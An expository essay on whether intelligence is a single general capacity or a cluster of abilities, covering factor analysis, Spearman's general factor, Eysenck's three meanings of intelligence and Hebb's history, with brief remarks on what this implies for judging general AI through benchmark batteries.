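# Is Intelligence One Capacity or a Cluster of Abilities, and What Follows for Judging General AI

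## The question and the statistics needed to state it

Psychologists use "intelligence" broadly to mean what people draw on when they reason, learn, solve unfamiliar problems and use what they know. They have disputed whether this is one capacity or several since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The disagreement shows in their definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, including Cyril Burt's "a capacity that enters into everything the child says or does or thinks" and Anne Anastasi's "not a single, unitary ability, but rather a composite of several functions".

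Suppose a teacher knows only that a pupil is good at algebra. Should she expect the pupil to be good at reading maps as well, and if so, why? There is fairly good evidence that she should expect it. In *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) collected 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 published test batteries, and every average correlation between one kind of ability and another was positive. Mathematics tests correlated at about 0.52 with tests of fluid reasoning (solving novel problems) and at about 0.30 with tests of visual processing (holding and manipulating mental images). In *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020) tested 2,660 British twins aged 19 to 22. Scores on a map-reading task in a virtual town correlated positively with all fifteen other spatial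 tests, and with a measure of general ability built from verbal and nonverbal tests the twins had taken between the ages of 7 and 16.

So the teacher should expect the pupil's map reading to be somewhat above average, but she could easily be wrong. At a correlation of 0.30, a pupil at the 84th percentile in mathematics is expected to be at only about the 62nd percentile in visual processing.

Explaining why performance on the two tasks is correlated is much harder. One capacity may help with both, algebra and maps may call on some of the same mental operations, or good schools may teach both well. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of the field, describes the correlation among cognitive tests as a universal finding whose cause is still a mystery.

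### Three claims that share one sentence

"Intelligence is one thing" can mean at least three things. The statistical claim is that scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively across the people tested, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold, so that a single dimension accounts for most of what the tests have in common. That dimension is called the general factor, or g, and calling it that doesn't imply anything about its cause. The causal claim is that a general capacity, a single real property of the mind, contributes to performance on all the tests, and that differences in it between people make the scores correlate. Krakauer (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, between "psychometric g" and "psychological g". The functional claim is that many distinct abilities belong together because they serve one purpose. For example, Dean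 Keith Simonton's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection refers to "a cluster of cognitive abilities that lead to successful adaptation".

Test scores can correlate even if no single capacity causes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates this with thermometers and economic indexes. Factor analysis of readings from mediocre thermometers in many different places will recover temperature, a physical quantity that caused all the readings. An economic index also condenses many related figures into one number, but it is calculated from those figures and doesn't cause them. A general factor computed from test scores could be a cause of the scores, like temperature, or only a summary of them, like the index, and the calculation would look the same either way.

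Now put all the thermometers in one room and hold the temperature constant. Temperature still causes every reading, yet the readings vary only through random error and no longer correlate. In the same way, a general capacity could be indispensable to every task in a battery and leave no trace in the correlations, provided everyone tested had the same amount of it. (The causal claim in its full form does presuppose a correlation, since a capacity cannot explain a pattern that is absent. What survives without the correlation is the part about one capacity doing the work.)

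The functional claim can be true without the other two. The heart, eyes and kidneys all help keep a person alive, but that is no reason to expect people with sharp eyesight to have efficient kidneys, or a single organ to do the work of all three. Correlation and a common cause also don't imply a common purpose. In measles, a rash, a cough and red eyes appear together because one virus causes them, but they don't jointly accomplish anything for the patient.

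### From correlations to a general factor

The correlation between two tests, written r, measures how closely people's standing on one follows their standing on the other. To compute it, an analyst standardises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, then multiplies each person's two standardised scores together and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. If r = 0.5, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on the first test has an expected score half a standard deviation above average on the second.

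A battery is the set of tests that an analyst examines together. Five tests make ten pairs and therefore ten correlations; sixteen tests make 120. A factor is a dimension, computed from all these correlations, that reproduces many of them from a few numbers. In the simplest model there is one factor, and each standardised score has two parts:

score on test j = (loading of test j × person's position on the factor) + remainder specific to test j

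A test's loading measures how strongly the test relates to the factor, and in this one-factor model it equals their correlation. If the model is right, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. If the verbal tests in a battery correlate with one another more strongly than the products of their loadings, one factor is not enough, and the analyst adds a group factor, a dimension that only some of the tests share.

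Malanchini and colleagues found that a single factor fitted their sixteen tests of spatial ability poorly, while a model with three group factors (navigation, object manipulation and visualization) beneath a general spatial factor fitted well. They used twin comparisons to estimate how much of people's differences on that general spatial factor was due to genes, and 45% of this genetic variance was independent of g. Whatever g is, it probably does not explain all the differences between people in spatial skills such as map reading.

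Analysts often express the strength of a general factor as the share of variance that falls on the first principal component. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the first component is the weighted sum of the test scores that spreads people out the most, given weights whose squares add up to 1. When all the tests correlate equally, the share follows from a short calculation. Each of the k standardised tests has a variance of 1, so the battery has a total variance of k. If every pair correlates at the same positive r, no test deserves more weight than another, and each gets a weight of 1/√k. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of k from the tests themselves plus k(k − 1)r from the pairs. The weights divide this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r, a quantity known as the component's eigenvalue. As a share of the total:

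share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For five tests that all correlate at 0.5, this gives (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 3/5, or 60%. If they all correlate at 0.8, it gives 4.2/5, or 84%.

The formula also shows how this percentage can mislead. In a battery of five uncorrelated tests, the first component still accounts for 20% of the variance, because each of the five components accounts for an equal share. The share is also higher in smaller batteries with the same correlations. At r = 0.5, it is 62.5% for four tests and 52.5% for twenty. Krakauer puts the typical share for human batteries at 40 to 60%, which in a battery of ten equally correlated tests corresponds to correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56. Because the share is calculated only from the correlations, a high one is evidence for the statistical claim but not for the causal claim.

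### How many factors to keep

A battery of k tests yields k components, and many of them reflect little besides noise, so analysts need a rule for how many to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a useful dimension should account for more variance than a single test. But in any finite sample, even unrelated tests correlate a little by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. For this reason, according to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, the criterion regularly keeps too many factors. Parallel analysis accounts for chance by generating many sets of random numbers with as many people and tests as the real data and computing the eigenvalues of each set. The analyst then keeps the real components in order for as long as each eigenvalue exceeds the average, or more strictly the 95th percentile, of the random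 eigenvalues at the same position. *Risky Business*, a paper on the factor analysis of surveys, reports that comparative studies consistently favour parallel analysis over both the Kaiser criterion and the scree test, in which the analyst looks for a bend in a plot of the eigenvalues.

The number of factors an analyst keeps can change the answer. An analyst who keeps one will report a single dimension, while one who keeps four will report a set of abilities under a general factor. The publisher of the French WISC-V, an edition of the widely used Wechsler intelligence test for children, claims that its fifteen subtests measure five abilities beneath a general factor. Lecerf and Canivez (2021), in *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*, reanalysed the published correlations for 1,049 children, and every statistical criterion they applied suggested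 three factors or fewer. They noted, however, that parallel analysis tends to keep too few factors when a general factor is strong, and they settled on four after inspecting larger solutions. They extracted the general factor's variance first, and it made up the largest portion. The four group factors added only small portions, so the dispute over the French data is mostly about the factors beneath the general one. In Chile, Rodríguez-Cancino and Concha-Salgado (2024), in *The Internal Structure of the WISC-V in Chile*, found both a four-factor and a five-factor hierarchy defensible for the same 853 children.

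### Differences between people and the make-up of one mind

Factor analysis describes how individuals in a population differ, not how an individual mind is structured. If a thousand identical copies of one person took the same tests, their scores would differ only by noise, so the analysis would find no real factors, however many separate abilities that person had.

The two levels sometimes agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* uses the example of height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a growing child gains weight as it gains height. The levels can also differ when two performances depend on the same limited resource. People with more free time may practise both chess and the piano more than busy people do, so that the two skills correlate across the population, even though time any one person spends on the piano leaves less time for chess.

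*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) compares how cognitive tasks correlate across people with how they correlate within each person from day to day. The researchers had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 complete nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory on about 100 days over six months. On an index of how evenly the nine tasks load on the first dimension, with a maximum of 3, the correlations across people scored 2.93. The within-person correlations scored 2.08 on average, and 1.06 once the researchers had removed gradual improvement through practice. These within-person correlations also varied from one individual to another. When the researchers used the correlations across people to predict how far someone would depart from their own trend on a given day, the predictions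 for almost all the tasks were no better than guessing that person's average.

This does not refute a general capacity. A capacity that hardly changes from day to day would add little to daily fluctuations even if every task drew on it, and nine tasks given to young adults are a narrow sample. But the study does undermine the habit of inferring the structure of a person from the structure of a population. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden had already objected to that habit on logical grounds in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. They argued that a factor may cause differences between people without the relation applying to any single person, and that anyone who wants to draw causal conclusions about individuals has to include individual processes in the model. Weinberger replied that such a variable, if it is a cause at all, must be a cause within the subject, an argument that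 *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) takes up. The disagreement is over whether a factor can explain why Anna outscores Ben without having any effect within Anna.

Judgements about general AI depend on which of these claims is true of AI systems. Krakauer observes that AI researchers treat results across batteries of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence, largely without reference to the research on human intelligence. If a general capacity underlies the scores, a system's success at algebra is evidence about its map reading and about tasks it has not been tested on. If the scores merely correlate across the systems tested so far, the same inference is reasonable for a similar system but may fail for one built or trained differently. If general intelligence is a set of abilities that together serve a purpose, a high average cannot make up for a missing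 ability, so an evaluator has to check each ability separately.

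## Eysenck's three meanings of intelligence

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, distinguished three meanings of the word "intelligence". For example, a surgeon who reports that an operation has spared a patient's intelligence may mean that the tissue on which thinking depends is undamaged, that the patient's IQ has not fallen, or that the patient can still hold down a job.

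Legg and Hutter list Eysenck's three definitions of intelligence. Intelligence A, or biological intelligence, is "the biological substrate of mental ability", meaning the anatomy and physiology of the brain. Intelligence B, or real-life intelligence, is how A shows itself in everyday behaviour, together with everything that influences this. Intelligence C, or test intelligence, is how well a person performs on psychometric tests of cognitive ability. For a shopkeeper, A would include how reliably her nerve cells transmit signals, B would include how well she buys stock and handles a difficult supplier, and C would be her score on an IQ test.

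### Where the letters come from

Legg and Hutter print these definitions under Eysenck's name without a reference. The wording for A closely matches a summary of Eysenck's position by the American psychologist Arthur Jensen (1994), so the phrasing may be Jensen's. The distinction between A and B is older than either man's use of it. Jensen describes Eysenck as following Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who tested neurosurgical patients in Montreal in the late 1930s.

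Hebb was trying to explain why surgeons could remove much of an adult's brain without lowering the patient's IQ, while damage in infancy held back both verbal and nonverbal abilities. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reconstructs his answer from letters and typescripts. In a talk to the American Psychological Association in September 1941, Hebb proposed that intellectual development includes (A) direct intellectual power, which grows as the nervous system matures and peaks around the start of adolescence, and (B) lasting changes in how a person perceives and approaches problems. Direct intellectual power produces these changes, but they can outlast it, so an adult who has lost some of that power still has a store of solutions.

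By 1949 Hebb had redefined A as a wholly innate potential for development, and B was the level at which a brain functions after that development. He thought nobody could observe either directly, though behaviour in many different situations gave a fair indication of B. An IQ test samples only a little of that behaviour, so it made sense to give the score its own letter, and Philip Vernon, a British psychologist, added C. Vernon's *Intelligence and Cultural Environment* (1969) has a chapter called "Intelligence A, B and C", published nineteen years before the 1988 paper that Eysenck cites for his own three meanings.

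Eysenck kept Hebb's letters A and B but changed their meanings. In 1949 Hebb used A for a potential that no instrument can detect, whereas Eysenck used it for the brain as it is, which electrodes and scanners can measure. According to Hebb's theory, experience permanently reorganises the brain's pathways, so an adult's brain already contains part of what Hebb called B. A correlation between a brain measure and a test score therefore does not show that the difference in scores is innate. Eysenck's B refers to a person's conduct rather than to the brain.

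### The causal order

In *Personality and intelligence*, edited by Robert Sternberg and Patricia Ruzgis, Eysenck replaced the scheme's letters with names: biological, psychometric, and social or practical intelligence. He defined psychometric intelligence in terms of the IQ and took it to consist of Spearman's general factor plus various narrower factors. Biological intelligence largely determines it, but environmental and social influences also affect it, and he put the ratio of biological to environmental influence at roughly 7:3. Social or practical intelligence is the application of IQ to success in life. It depends largely on IQ but also on personality, motivation and circumstances. Alcoholism, impulsivity or a psychiatric disorder, for example, can prevent a person from making good use of a high IQ. Because it involves so much besides ability, Eysenck considered this use of the word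 "too broad to be scientifically useful" and left it out of the rest of the chapter.

Eysenck's order makes sense only if psychometric intelligence is the ability that a test measures, since performance on an IQ test doesn't itself make anyone a better surgeon. "Test intelligence" then covers both a performance and the ability inferred from it, and the two can differ. Eysenck describes a study in which Jensen gave fifty undergraduates Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, with no time limit, and recorded without their knowledge how long they took. Extraverts scored about the same as introverts but finished sooner. Extraversion correlated at only −0.13 with the score and at −0.46 with the time taken. Eysenck inferred that a time limit would have given the extraverts a distinct advantage. If he was right, changing the instructions would have changed the students'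 relative test intelligence without changing their brains.

Like a factor, the 7:3 ratio describes differences between people, so it doesn't mean that biology supplies 70 of a person's 100 IQ points. It resembles the usual estimates of heritability, the share of a population's variance that genetic differences account for. Boyle, Stankov and colleagues (2016), in *Hans J. Eysenck and Raymond B. Cattell on intelligence and personality*, attribute 30 to 40% of the variance in test intelligence to non-genetic influences. But they add that the genetic share rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in later adulthood, so no single ratio holds for both ages. "Genetic" also doesn't mean the same as "biological", since childhood malnutrition is an environmental influence that acts on the brain.

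Hebb had been much more cautious about inferring innate potential from test scores. Psychologists of his day agreed that black Americans' lower average scores did not show lower innate ability, because their schooling and opportunities were worse. Hebb pointed out that white Americans also differed in schooling and opportunity, so the same objection applied to comparisons among them. Scores would be a reliable guide to differences in innate potential only if the people compared had identical social backgrounds, which no two people have.

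### Levels and abilities

Eysenck's three intelligences are levels, running from the brain to the test score to the use a person makes of ability in life. He was therefore not an early supporter of the cluster view, which divides intelligence into abilities that exist side by side in the same person, such as verbal and spatial ability. Hebb had similarly warned that A and B were two meanings of one word, not two kinds of intelligence.

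Raymond Cattell's work shows how easily a distinction between levels can become one between abilities. Cattell, a British-born psychologist working in the United States, spoke at the same 1941 meeting as Hebb. Soon afterwards he drafted a theory of "fluid" ability, a general power to perceive relations, and "crystallized" ability, the habits of judgement that fluid ability leaves behind. Hebb recognised his own hypothesis and complained, and in October Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of the theory. Brown concludes that the theory is Hebb's under new names, and the letters establish Hebb's priority for the basic idea. But Cattell later treated the two as abilities that different tests could measure, and in 1963 he reported separate factors for them in the scores of 277 schoolchildren. Cattell's student John Horn stressed this difference from Hebb, since tests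 can measure fluid ability but not Hebb's A.

Eysenck believed in a general capacity, which Gottfredson (2016), in the sympathetic account *Hans Eysenck's theory of intelligence, and what it reveals about him*, describes as a property of the whole brain: how efficiently it processes information. When asked at a symposium to define intelligence, Eysenck answered "error-free transmission of information through the cortex", according to Fogarty in *Intelligence*.

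Whether intelligence is one thing or many is a separate question at each level, and the answers need not match. In the brain, the question is whether some overall property, such as speed or accuracy, affects every task or whether separate systems handle different tasks. On tests, it is how many factors a battery yields. In life, it is whether people who succeed in one sphere tend to succeed in others. Eysenck believed that intelligence was one thing in the brain, and he accepted a general factor on tests along with some two dozen narrower ones. Another psychologist could accept the same general factor on tests and still hold that many unrelated brain processes produce it.

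Whether tests show one ability or several may depend on who takes them. Eysenck discusses a study in which Gustav Lienert gave thirteen tests to about a thousand schoolchildren and compared the quarter who scored highest on a neuroticism questionnaire with the quarter who scored lowest. The average correlation between tests was 0.33 in the low-neuroticism group and 0.27 in the high-neuroticism group. By the formula in the previous section, the first component would explain about 38% of the variance in the low group and 33% in the high group. Yet Lienert extracted eight factors from the low group and only four from the high group, so the group with the stronger general dimension also had more factors. Cohen and Wittemann gave fourteen tests to 2,000 eighth-graders and found much the same structure at every level of neuroticism. Eysenck regarded the question as unsettled.

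Some evidence also suggests that life outcomes share a common dimension. In the 1970s the economist Paul Taubman estimated the heritability of educational attainment, occupation and income at 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. David Fulker then calculated that the genetic influences on these outcomes correlated with one another at between 0.44 and 0.62. Gottfredson calls this "a general success factor", and Eysenck thought it probably reflected genes that also influence general intelligence. But education helps people into better-paid occupations. Genes that directly affected only schooling, perhaps through health or patience, would therefore influence all three outcomes, even if there were no general capacity for success.

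### From the brain to the test

Factor analysis does not establish what causes the general factor, so Eysenck looked for the cause in genetics and neurophysiology. His research concentrated on the link between biological and test intelligence, starting with mental speed.

In a reaction-time experiment, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on, or chooses the right button from several. Boyle and colleagues report that in Jensen's studies, people who scored higher on intelligence tests responded faster on both kinds of task, with correlations of about 0.20 to 0.30. Squaring these correlations shows that speed on these tasks accounts for about 4 to 9% of the variance in test scores. Higher scorers' reaction times also vary less from trial to trial, which eventually led Eysenck to shift his emphasis from speed to errors in the transmission of signals. Boyle and colleagues doubt that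 speed and consistency reflect two separate mechanisms, because they are highly correlated. They also cite research by Roberts and Stankov in which measures of mental speed split into several factors, which makes speed a poor candidate for the one basic process behind intelligence.

Eysenck's other line of evidence came from the electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers play a tone or flash a light many times and average the responses. Two of his students, Elaine and Alan Hendrickson, devised a measure of the averaged trace's complexity, and Eysenck reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 with intelligence in children. Other laboratories failed to replicate the Hendricksons' findings. Eysenck and his colleague Paul Barrett at first suspected differences in method, but they then reported that the original results did not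 replicate at the institution that had produced them.

The correlation between brain size and test scores is better established, though modest. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences*, found a correlation of 0.24 across 88 studies. They also found signs that researchers had often left small correlations unpublished. Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain Volume and Intelligence*, argued that brief, poor tests had lowered the figure, and they estimated 0.39 for studies that used excellent tests. At these correlations, brain size accounts for about 6% and 15% of the variance in scores.

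If biological intelligence accounted for 70% of the variance in test scores, as the 7:3 ratio might suggest, a perfect measure of it would correlate with those scores at about 0.84, the square root of 0.7. No single brain measure comes close to that. Estimates like 70% come from studies of relatives, which can show that genes influence scores without showing what the genes do in the brain.

Gottfredson believes brain imaging has vindicated Eysenck. She points out that cognitive scores correlate with almost every feature of the brain that researchers have imaged, in both grey and white matter. This is good evidence that test intelligence has a biological basis, but weaker evidence for a general capacity, since many small, separate contributions would also produce correlations all over the brain. The results on efficiency, the property Eysenck favoured, are mixed. A 1988 imaging study by Richard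 Haier and colleagues found that higher scorers used less glucose in the brain while solving problems. Boyle and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that found little evidence of greater neural efficiency in highly intelligent people, though it did find that their frontal and parietal regions were better integrated.

Some of Eysenck's research on whether personality predicts death from cancer and heart disease has been discredited. In 2019 an enquiry by King's College London, which his old institute had joined, judged 26 papers he wrote with Ronald Grossarth-Maticek to be unsafe, and journals have since retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The enquiry did not examine his work on intelligence, and the three meanings are definitions that don't depend on his data. Still, it is a reason to take evidence for the biological link from other laboratories, which is where the figures for reaction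 time and brain size come from.

### From the test to working life

Researchers have studied the link between test intelligence and real-life intelligence mostly in the workplace, by correlating employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.23 for unskilled work, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, and 0.58 for professional and managerial work.

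Analysts arrive at the correlation of 0.51 by adjusting the observed correlation upwards, because errors in supervisors' ratings weaken it. They adjust it again for range restriction. If a firm hires only high-scoring applicants, its employees' test scores differ little, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all the applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accepted the first adjustment but objected to how earlier analysts had made the second. In most of the studies, researchers had tested employees whom the firm had hired for reasons other than their test scores. Such employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so they need little correction. Earlier analysts had nevertheless corrected every study as if the firm had hired by test score. Without this overcorrection,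 the estimate fell to 0.31.

Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees are a selected group too. Interviews and educational requirements favour people of higher ability, and weak performers leave, so an analyst who makes no correction will underestimate the correlation. Sackett and his colleagues answered that such indirect selection seldom narrows the range of ability by much. The two sides disagree about how applicants and employees differed, which the original studies, many of them fifty years old, did not record. In 2024 Sackett, Demeke and colleagues analysed studies from this century and estimated a still lower correlation of 0.22 after corrections.

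An applicant at the 84th percentile on the test would be expected to perform at about the 70th percentile on the job if the correlation is 0.51, the 62nd if it is 0.31 and the 59th if it is 0.22. Test intelligence predicts job performance on any of these estimates, but if the lower ones are right, the other influences on Eysenck's list could matter a great deal.

A supervisor's rating is also a narrow and fallible measure of real-life intelligence. Gottfredson recounts that sociologists suspected employers of simply favouring people like themselves. High scorers would then get better jobs and ratings even if their ability made no difference to the work. She responded by studying the work itself and found that jobs differed mainly in the cognitive complexity of their tasks. Schmidt and Hunter's figures fit her view that ability has practical value, because the correlation rises with the complexity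 of the job. The figures don't rule out favouritism, because it could also be stronger in the professions than in unskilled work.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a man with an IQ of 140 drinks heavily and loses one job after another. On Eysenck's scheme, he can without contradiction have high test intelligence and low real-life intelligence. But a defender of the scheme can put any mismatch between a score and a life down to drink, temperament or bad luck, so a single case can't count against it. Only correlations across many people can test it. The case also raises a dispute about the word "intelligence". Eysenck would say that the man has intelligence and fails to use it, while psychologists who count the use of one's abilities as part of intelligence, as Sternberg does, would say that he lacks some.

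The skilled trader who fails school tests is harder for Eysenck to explain. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Arithmetic Skills Do Not Transfer Between Applied and Academic Mathematics*, studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them did complicated sums correctly while selling, yet they could not solve problems of equal or lesser difficulty in the abstract form used in schools. The researchers also tested 471 schoolchildren who had never worked in a market. These children did better on simple abstract problems, but only 1% solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

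An examiner who saw only the working children's school arithmetic would seriously underestimate what they could do. An IQ test might not have misjudged them, since it differs from a school arithmetic test and the children might have scored normally on one like Raven's matrices. The schoolchildren's failure at market arithmetic is at least as informative, because children who were good at sums in class should have managed more of it if it were just general ability applied to selling. Skill at this level seems to depend heavily on where a person acquired it, which Eysenck's scheme can include only among the "other factors".

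A brain injury that leaves IQ intact separates biological from test intelligence. Brown describes K.M., a 27-year-old man who had large parts of both frontal lobes removed to treat his epilepsy. His IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 after it. Practice may explain part of the gain, because Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield tested him repeatedly, and relief from seizures may explain another part. Hebb and Penfield still believed that so large a lesion must have impaired something, and they suggested looking for the impairment in how such patients learn in social situations, take the initiative and organise their affairs. In Eysenck's terms, they expected the damage to show in K.M.'s real-life intelligence even though it had not lowered his test intelligence.

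Whether a score drops after an injury can also depend on which tests are used. Another of Hebb's patients, R.M., had lost part of his right temporal lobe. He scored about one and a half standard deviations above average on language tests, but below average on most of the nonverbal tests, and he failed one of those completely. Hebb remarked that R.M.'s verbal results and conversation might easily have been taken as proof that his intelligence was unimpaired. Hebb concluded that a single score was useless for describing a damaged brain, although he thought the idea of a general level remained useful for growing children, whose abilities develop at about the same rate.

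## The argument for one general capacity

The general factor that Eysenck hoped to trace to the brain goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman wanted to know whether performance on the simple tasks used in early psychology laboratories was related to intelligence in ordinary life. Francis Galton had reported in 1883 that men of marked ability were unusually good at telling nearly equal weights apart. Later experimenters disagreed, and some found no relation between such tasks and general ability. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed their methods and tested the relation again.

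### Spearman's pupils and their scores

Spearman tested 123 people in five series. In one of the more careful series, he interviewed the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, one at a time, at his own house. Each child judged which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. Spearman recorded the smallest difference each child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. He also collected rankings of the children's cleverness in school and their common sense outside it.

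His best-known figures come from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. Thirty-three boys took the pitch test together, and Spearman obtained their examination rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age. Twenty-two of the boys took music lessons. He analysed these boys separately, because practice sharpens the ear, and he had a ranking of their musical talent as well. Their results correlated as follows:

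| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average 0.61. Spearman was more impressed by their order. They fall or stay level along each row and down each column, except that mathematics correlates more strongly with music than with pitch.

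Spearman explained this order with what psychologists now call the two-factor theory. Each test score has a general part, which reflects a function common to all intellectual activities, and a specific part, which is unrelated to the specific part of any other test. Despite its name, this is the one-factor model, since the tests share only the general part. Classics depends heavily on the common function and music much less, so classics scores correlate more strongly with scores in the other subjects. A boy with enough specific talent for music can still be a fine musician and a poor scholar, and he noted that the school's best musician was far from the top of the class.

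Twenty-two boys is a very small sample. Spearman put the probable error of most of these correlations at about 0.01 to 0.03, meaning that half of all chance deviations should be smaller than that. The standard formula gives about 0.09 for a correlation of 0.6 among 22 people, so chance may explain much of the table's neat order.

Spearman's boldest conclusion depended on a formula he devised to correct for inaccurate measurement, which weakens correlations. In the village school, the sensory tests correlated with the rankings of intelligence at only 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25. He divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got slightly more than 1. After checking this result by a second method, he concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was also what the rankings had in common.

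To show that the reasoning worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52, and the formula raised this to 1.00, which was correct, since they had aimed at the same bands. The formula is sound, but it magnifies errors when the measurements are poor. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25, which could easily have happened by chance among 24 children, the corrected correlation would have been about 0.87.

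### The test of a single factor

Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, gave the pattern an exact form. Suppose that four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one factor and have nothing else in common. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings:

| | Test 2 (0.7) | Test 3 (0.6) | Test 4 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
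| Test 3 (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Now divide the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations. Pairing test 1 with test 2, and test 3 with test 4, gives 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. Pairing test 1 with test 3, and test 2 with test 4, gives 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168. The remaining arrangement gives 0.40 × 0.42, which is 0.168 again. The products agree because each contains all four loadings exactly once:

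r12 × r34 = (0.8 × 0.7) × (0.6 × 0.5) = (0.8 × 0.6) × (0.7 × 0.5) = r13 × r24

The difference between two such products is a tetrad difference, and psychologists call it a vanishing tetrad when it is zero. An analyst can also calculate the loadings from the correlations alone. For example, r12 × r13 / r23 = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of test 1's loading.

Real tests can fail this check. If tests 1 and 2 were both vocabulary tests and correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the first product would rise to 0.21 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and one factor could no longer reproduce the table. For the four school subjects in Spearman's data, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With so few boys, differences of this size don't count against a single factor, but the agreement is too rough to support one strongly.

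Spearman had already found a failure of this kind in 1904, when he compared two Latin papers with two French ones. What the Latin papers shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the French papers shared, so he restricted the theory to activities that are "at all dissimilar". The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute unless the analyst decides which tests are dissimilar before looking at the correlations.

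### The argument in four steps

The argument from these correlations to a general capacity has three premises about test scores and a fourth about their cause:

1. Scores on all cognitive tests correlate positively.
2. One factor accounts for most of what the tests share.
3. Different batteries yield the same factor.
4. The best explanation is that one capacity contributes to performance on every test.

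Arthur Jensen was the most prominent later defender of this argument. In *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* (1994), he compared intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning matter, and urged psychologists to drop the word "intelligence". He wanted them to start from observable abilities and study how these correlate, so his case for g doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

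### Whether all tests correlate

Jensen counted a performance as a mental ability if it was voluntary, repeatable and measurable against an objective standard, and if differences in people's senses, strength or dexterity explained very little of the variation in it. He reported finding no two such abilities that were consistently uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, in a large unselected sample. The 47,231 correlations that Niileksela and colleagues collected from test manuals suggest the same.

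One objection is that test-makers choose the tests. A publisher who drops every subtest that fails to correlate with the rest will get a positive manifold whatever the human mind is like. Jensen also explained some apparent exceptions by saying that the tests did not measure mental abilities, which could make the premise true by definition. However, his criteria for a mental ability don't involve correlations, so a researcher can apply them before seeing the results.

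A more serious worry is that test batteries leave out whole kinds of ability. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) excluded a test of aesthetic judgement because they judged it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. They had also left out tests of auditory ability, originality and drawing to save time. Spearman's results are slightly reassuring, since musical talent correlated with every school subject. But nobody can test everything people do with their minds, so "all cognitive tests" means all the tests that psychologists have thought worth giving.

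Correlations between tests also depend on who is tested. Clark Wissler found that Columbia University students' scores on laboratory tests had an average correlation of only 0.09. Spearman replied that university students are a selected group, so their abilities vary less than those of the general population. He added that the Columbia examiners had rushed each student through 22 tests in 45 minutes while also recording the shape of the student's nose and ears.

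The reply about selection is a good one, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.5 in the population because each has half its variance from a general factor. In a selected group with half the usual standard deviation on that factor, the factor's variance falls to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125, while each test keeps its specific variance of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2, although the tests are the same and work in the same way. Low correlations in a selected group are therefore weak evidence against the positive manifold. (Researchers who mix children of different ages can make the opposite mistake, because older children do better at nearly everything.)

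### How much one factor accounts for

Krakauer says the first component in human test batteries typically accounts for 40 to 60% of all the variance, which includes random error and whatever is specific to each test. The premise concerns only the variance that the tests share, and the general factor accounts for a larger share of that. Even so, Jensen's own claim was more cautious than the premise. He wrote that g often accounts for more of the shared variance than any other single factor, but only sometimes for more than all the others combined.

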